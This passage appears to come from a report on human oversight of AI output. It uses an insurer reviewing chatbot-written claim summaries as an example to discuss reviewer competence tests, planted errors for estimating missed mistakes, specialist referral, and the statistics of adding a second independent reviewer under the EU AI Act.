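| Require sources or tests | Full checking takes too long | Access to sources tested with an AI checker; benefit for human reviewers is an inference |
| Add a second independent check | One reviewer misses too many errors | Groups tested on code and spreadsheets; automated ratings tested with doctors; a second human reviewer of AI output is an inference |

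Velasco and colleagues recommend documented competence assessments for people who oversee high-risk systems, repeated at least once a year or when the system changes. They advise against certificates for now because nobody has a validated way to measure the learning a certificate would represent. An employer can still test people on the specific task. For example, the insurer could give applicants for the clerk's job a set of summaries with the claim files and count the errors they find.

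The test needs to be long enough, because with only ten errors the insurer could easily choose the wrong person. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors in the long run would find six or more of the ten about one time in six, and a reviewer who catches 60% would find four or fewer equally often. With 50 errors, the weaker reviewer would find 30 or more in under 1% of tests. The test should also include many correct summaries, so that no one can pass by flagging everything.

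A test before appointment will not show whether the reviewer stays careful after months of routine work. Airports address a similar problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. The insurer could mix summaries with known errors in with the real ones, tell the clerk which errors went unnoticed, and remove the planted summaries before they reach a manager.

Inserted errors can also help the insurer estimate how many real ones are getting through:

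estimated real errors = real errors caught / share of inserted errors caught

Suppose the insurer adds 20 wrong summaries to 400 real ones. The clerk catches 12 of the 20, or 60%, along with 24 real errors. The insurer can estimate that there were 24 / 0.6 = 40 real errors and that the clerk missed about 16. Without the inserted errors, the insurer would know only about the 24 that the clerk caught.

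This estimate assumes that the inserted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If the inserted errors were easier to find and the clerk caught only 40% of the real ones, there would have been 60 real errors and 36 would have got through. The insurer should therefore use mistakes from real summaries where possible, including omissions. It should also report false alarms, so that the clerk doesn't just learn to flag more.

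The clerk will still miss some errors because they don't know enough about insurance. The insurer could send summaries of unusual policies to a claims specialist instead. A specialist would probably catch more errors, but not all, since wrong recommendations still misled the physicians in the trials.

The insurer should not rely only on the clerk to decide which summaries need a specialist, because people are poor at telling which answers to doubt. It could also refer summaries to a specialist based on fixed categories, such as all claims involving a particular exclusion, or on the system's own uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which an AI system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides alone if the set contains only one answer, and a person chooses if it contains several.

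For certain tasks, this method made people's decisions more accurate when they could choose only from the system's set of answers. It was designed for questions with a fixed list of possible answers, so it may not work for summaries. Nobody reviews the cases in which the system is sure, even when it is wrong, so an employer would still need to check some of them at random.

People may also know enough to find an error but lack the time to look for it. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that people may accept an output without properly verifying it when checking takes more time or mental effort than they have, even if they are not especially inclined to trust it. Making the check easier may help in such cases.

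Suppose the clerk has three hours to check 100 summaries and needs 12 minutes to compare each one with its file. They can check 15. If the chatbot linked each statement to the exact page of the file, each comparison might take three minutes, and the clerk could check 60. If the clerk chose summaries at random and found every error in the ones they checked, they would find an average of 1.5 of the ten errors with the slow method and six with the fast one.

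Links would not reveal omissions, but the clerk could check for those with a list of exclusions taken directly from the policy. A programmer could similarly run tests based on what the program is supposed to do. If the same chatbot writes both the program and the tests, it may make the same mistake in each.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, so each misses 40 out of 100. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will miss 40% of the 40 errors the first missed, so together they will miss 16. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they will still miss 40.

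Real reviewers may fall somewhere in between. If *m* is the share of errors that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

missed by both = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5, they would miss 28%. Reviewers who know different things could miss less than 16%, because each might catch what the other overlooks. A claims specialist and someone who knows the chatbot's usual failures might make a better pair than two people who learned to use it in the same office.

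A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. Suppose each reviewer independently flags 10% of correct summaries, and the insurer rechecks anything either one flags. In 100 summaries with ten errors, the pair would catch 8.4 errors on average instead of six, but also flag about 17 correct summaries instead of nine. The insurer could reduce the false alarms by acting only when both reviewers object, but the pair would then catch only 36% of the errors, compared with 60% for one reviewer alone.

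The AI Act requires a second human check in one situation. Under Article 14(5), organisations may not act on a match from certain remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either person can therefore stop the organisation from acting on a false match. EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

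The word "separately" matters because the second reviewer may look less carefully after seeing that the first has approved an output. An employer can reduce this risk by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer and asking both reviewers to work from the original source.

Even reviewers who work separately may become less careful because they know someone else is checking too. If each caught only 40% of errors instead of 60%, together they would miss 36% even if their misses were independent, barely less than the 40% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. The insurer could test for this by giving both reviewers the same inserted errors and comparing which ones each misses.
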